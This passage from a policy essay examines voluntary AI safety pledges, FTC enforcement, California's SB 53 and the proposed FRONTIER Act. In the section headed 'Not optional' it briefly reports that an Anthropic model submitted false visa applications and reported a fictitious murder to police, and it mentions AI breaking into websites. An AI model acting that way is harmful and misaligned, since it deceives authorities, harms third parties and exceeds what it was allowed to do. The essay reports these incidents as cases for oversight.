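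However, a stricter accord may not have been possible. Trump opposed new AI rules and might not have hosted the signing of a text that limited the pace of development. The mild terms also don't fully explain who joined, since Microsoft and Amazon did not. The outside audit goes beyond the red-teaming that companies promised in 2023 and 2024. If it leads xAI to let a competent auditor examine its controls for the first time, the accord could reduce risk at the company where there is the most to reduce.

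### When a broken promise becomes deception

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. Existing law may still give it some force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarises, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. It must also be material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's decision.

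The FTC would have a strong case against Meta if the company announced that an independent auditor had checked its AI agent, people paid for the agent partly for that reason, and there was no auditor. Its case would be much weaker if it claimed that Meta's controls weren't "robust", because the word has no agreed meaning. The December deadlines therefore make the accord easier to enforce, except for the board meeting, which the companies only "will aim to" hold.

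The FTC brings cases over false claims about AI. In August it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). That sum would be trivial for a frontier developer. The greater threat is the much larger penalties a company can face if it later breaks an FTC order. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of an earlier privacy order.

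Enforcing promises in this way could discourage companies from making them. Microsoft and Amazon can't break a promise they never made, so a cautious lawyer might advise any company not to sign, or to sign only vague texts. The law against unfair practices avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a promise, but the FTC then has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, insisted on that proof two years ago when he opposed penalising the maker of an AI writing tool. Under either approach, the FTC protects consumers, usually after the harm has occurred, whereas most victims of a catastrophe might never have used the model.

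On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The inquiry didn't arise from the accord. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

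Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also wanted some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*), where investigators would look for promises the companies hadn't kept. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, so a company that breaks a public promise may face more than one enforcer.

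It is unclear whether the FTC would act on a breach of the accord. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, a law firm's briefing, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A missing auditor would fall into the second category. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting on the deadlines, so he would probably hear of a breach. But he tends to follow the president's priorities, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

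### "Not optional"

The administration soon demanded more than the companies had promised. The accord doesn't require companies to report incidents to anyone outside the company. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted false visa applications and reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police, the task force said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate late reports. The statement didn't specify any penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report.

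Clayton said that month that the task force was considering a legal duty to report incidents. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that breaks into websites. Kupor suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. That would fix the accord's main defect, which is that nobody outside the company is entitled to know what the auditor found. Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' second deadline.

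### The June testing order and the Dumfries House Principles

An executive order that Trump signed at the start of June 2026 addresses the same dangers differently, by asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence, so a company can decline.

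Unlike the accord's auditors, government testers are not chosen by the company, and they know whether they have received a model. But they see the model only shortly before the public does. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it. The accord also covers training, and an auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment might have found the weakness.

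The ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are much vaguer than either. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control. Reports differ on whether companies signed them. Citing the BBC, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Associated Press report *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (WSOC-TV, 2026) describes company representatives only as "on hand" when the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the text.

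Whether a company signed the accord or only sent someone to the launch could matter in law, because signing is a public statement about the company's conduct, and attending may promise nothing. But the principles are so general that an enforcer would struggle to prove a company had broken one. If the BBC is right, Microsoft signed this text two months after not signing one that would have required an auditor.

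## Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

A law could give officials the right to read auditors' findings, which the White House accord does not. Critics fear that such accords make a law less likely. Economists and political scientists have studied whether this happens in environmental policy, where companies have often made promises while legislators were considering rules.

### Promising just enough

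People will campaign for a law only if it seems worth the effort. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth $10 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $4 million, leaving a gain of $6 million. If the companies first take voluntary steps worth $6 million, the law would add only $4 million, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public still gains $6 million, and the companies avoid the stricter rules.

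Nobody loses in this example. Maxwell and colleagues argue that self-regulation can leave everyone better off because it spares them a political fight. This requires the public to be able to judge what the voluntary steps are worth. If steps that look worth 6 are worth 1, the public loses 5 units and may not find out until it is too late to pass a law. The people who decide whether to campaign must also be the ones at risk, but most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would live outside the country that failed to regulate.

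The harder it is to pass a law, the less companies have to offer. If the campaign cost 9 units instead of 4, voluntary steps worth 1 would be enough to prevent the campaign, and if it cost more than 10, the companies wouldn't need to offer anything. This fits with the White House accord being mild, since President Trump opposed new rules. It may also fit the timing, since the companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections and accepted deadlines a month after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. But the timing could be a coincidence, because the task force that agreed on the deadlines didn't exist until October.

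Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic pollution when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. The measure is imperfect, since a company might cut its pollution because its neighbours had joined such groups, even if legislators planned no new rules.

Even a promise that does some good can postpone a better law. In Egorov and Harstad's model (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A year's delay in regulating routine pollution means another year of pollution, whereas in AI a year is long enough for an open-weight model to match everything the closed developers can do today.

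### Who stops asking for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken the demand for law. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The critics' fear therefore has some experimental support.

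The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A developer that refuses to sign may therefore do some unintended good by reminding people that the problem remains. For the same reason, a pledge presented as the whole industry's, as Mark Zuckerberg presented the accord, is the kind most likely to satisfy people who would otherwise want a law.

These results come from answers to researchers' questions about the environment, and they may not predict how senators vote on AI, because senators also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and the president. Other experiments sometimes found the opposite effect: a company's announcement of a new practice increased support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics, perhaps because the announcement drew attention to the problem.

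Voluntary pledges don't seem to have made American voters complacent about AI so far. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls taken more than three years after the first White House commitments, in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Support might have been higher without the pledges, although the 86% figure had little room to rise.

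### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

Wiener argued for the bill by saying that it required large developers to do what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. The episode suggests that these companies objected more to enforcement than to testing. A company can sincerely intend to test its models and still not want a state to sue it over how it does so. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them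 and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whatever their use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security, which is also the usual criticism of pledges. He added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If pledges had displaced the bill, one would expect him to have argued instead that the companies were already doing enough.

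Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. The new law drops the compulsory audits and relies on the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul to publish. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. xAI and Meta have declined some voluntary pledges, but companies covered by SB 53 can't opt out.

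However, each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law requires even a developer that never promised anything to make a promise, but lets the developer decide how much to promise.

### A promise for the lawyers

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because what they write in the framework can now cost them money. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, write one document to comply with the law and keep another for the commitments it actually means. Anthropic changed the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it made its promise to pause conditional.

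A more charitable reading is that keeping two documents preserves Anthropic's more ambitious commitments. If every ambitious sentence carried a possible fine, the company's lawyers would probably remove most of them, and the public could hold it only to the cautious version. But the attorney general largely cannot enforce the ambitious version, so SB 53 probably does more to raise the standard at developers that had promised little than to hold the most careful ones to everything they have said.

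Vague wording can cause disputes under a law as well as under a voluntary pledge. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards didn't apply to that model. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December, and the states that sued OpenAI in October relied on consumer protection laws.

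New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers much the same companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, an essay favouring a single national standard, lockestep1776 complains that a developer covered by both laws must meet the shorter deadline, so New York has in effect rewritten California's rule. This is mostly an advantage for reducing catastrophic risk, because one state can tighten the rules for every large developer without waiting for the others. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

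Pledges don't seem to have been the main obstacle where state bills have failed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, proposed a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The White House sent a one-line memo calling the bill "unfixable", and it never reached a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

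### Congress on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single objection is enough to stop a bill. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bill was already in trouble before the accord, so its failure that day does not show that the accord killed it. All three of its sponsors were Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

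Cruz had been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported hours before the White House lunch, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that those talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties hadn't agreed on a text. Warner thought the bill focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened.

Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. He argued that Congress didn't yet understand the technology and that the requirement might even cover software for prescribing drugs, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Other Republicans told Reuters, in *'I'm not a doomer'*, that they favoured limited government or wanted to let the private sector compete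 first. They objected to regulation itself, and presumably would have done so even if no company had made a safety pledge.

The accord may still have made it easier to do nothing afterwards. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. But Trump had wanted light regulation long before September. On his first day back in office, he repealed President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Biden had issued that binding rule in 2023, three months after the first White House commitments.

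### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The quoted words also appear in SB 53.

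The bill goes further than either California or the accord. Every year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had complied with its framework. A developer that had spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years would also need a second kind of review, from a government-licensed organisation. This reviewer would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an auditor under the accord, it couldn't approve a weak safeguard just because it worked as the company intended, and it could lose its licence if it approved models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate.

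The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if catastrophe were imminent, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The companies' pledges give no outsider that power.

The trade-off is preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. The draft that preceded the bill would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed the override and a weak administration then neglected the federal duties, developers would have fewer enforceable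 obligations than they have now.

Since the elections, Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and has added audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The Democrats will control both houses from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.

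### What the companies ask for

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies restrain themselves to avoid a law, yet several AI developers are asking for one. A company might sincerely want regulation, or it might want a mild federal law that protects it from stricter state ones. Its position on whether federal law should preempt state law helps to show which.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 proposal covered preemption of state laws in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. The law would need those methods, thresholds and institutions to work. OpenAI may have left them open because they are technical and officials should settle them, but if legislators adopted the finished parts first, they would remove the state laws before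 anything replaced them.

Eight days later Anthropic published a proposal under which outside testers would have to examine models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block a model that failed (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). On 30 November Amodei added that any federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

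These positions would expose Anthropic to more state rules and more lawsuits, so they don't look like an attempt to escape regulation. But they have had little effect on the company so far, because Congress hasn't acted on them. Its support for SB 53 is better evidence, since that bill became law. thezvi agrees with Amodei on preemption and liability but doubts that anyone can design a mandatory risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Without inspectors who can check what is behind the report, the law might only produce more documents like the one Anthropic wrote for California.

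### Which laws the pledges helped to write

If pledges displace laws, one would expect legislators to cite the pledges when voting against bills, and bills to lose supporters after a pledge appears. Companies would also fight bills that require what they have already promised, and relax their commitments once the threat of legislation has passed. If pledges prepare the way for laws, one would expect the legal duties to resemble the promises, and companies to accept them with little resistance.

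Much of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 fits the view that pledges prepare laws. The safety framework began as a company's own policy, became a joint pledge, and then became part of a state law and a federal bill. The view that pledges delay laws fits the companies' resistance to SB 1047, but not the veto or the objections to the Senate bills. The table compares the companies' promises with what legislators have done about them.

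| Duty | In the pledges | In SB 53 | In the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, at Seoul | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with it | Yes, with no penalty | Yes, with fines | Yes, with a yearly outside audit |
| Let an outsider judge whether safeguards are good enough | Only in general terms | No | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | No | The government could intervene if catastrophe were imminent |

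California's SB 53 turned the companies' promises about disclosure into law but left their promises to hold back dangerous models voluntary, though these matter most for catastrophic risk. Pledges may therefore have displaced a stronger law even while supplying the text of a weaker one. Legislators who start from what companies already do will find plenty of published documents to copy but very few examples of a company holding back a model.

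But SB 53 might have been the strongest bill Newsom would sign even if there had been no pledges to copy. We would need to know what was in the drafts that legislators abandoned and what the companies told them in private. The new Congress will provide a clearer test. If senators who supported a safety bill before 29 September now oppose one and cite the accord as their reason, that would be the first good evidence in Washington that pledges displace laws. The evidence would be even stronger if the accord's signatories lobbied against making its four layers compulsory.

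### Whether a law would entrench the largest companies

Some opponents of regulation think the companies want a law because, like private certification, it would hurt smaller rivals more than it would hurt them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also call for developers to explain in their frameworks how they use accepted industry practices, most of which the largest developers wrote.

The bill's size limits answer much of this objection. Suppose the yearly audit costs $5 million. A company that only just qualifies has spent about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit adds 1.5% to that spending, or 0.15% for a company that has spent ten times as much. Even 1.5% is unlikely to keep the smaller company out of the market, and a start-up below the limits pays nothing. In December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that differing state rules are expensive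 for small businesses to follow, which is an argument for one national law rather than for no law.

Licensed reviewers could do more to entrench the large companies. If only two or three organisations qualified, the biggest developers might book most of their time, and a competitor could wait months for the assessment it needed. The government could reduce this problem by licensing more reviewers, though it would have to find enough skilled people.

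The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds could also become too high. The act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold or the spending thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a model as dangerous as today's best for less than $1 billion and not have to publish a framework. Congress would have to amend the law to cover that developer.
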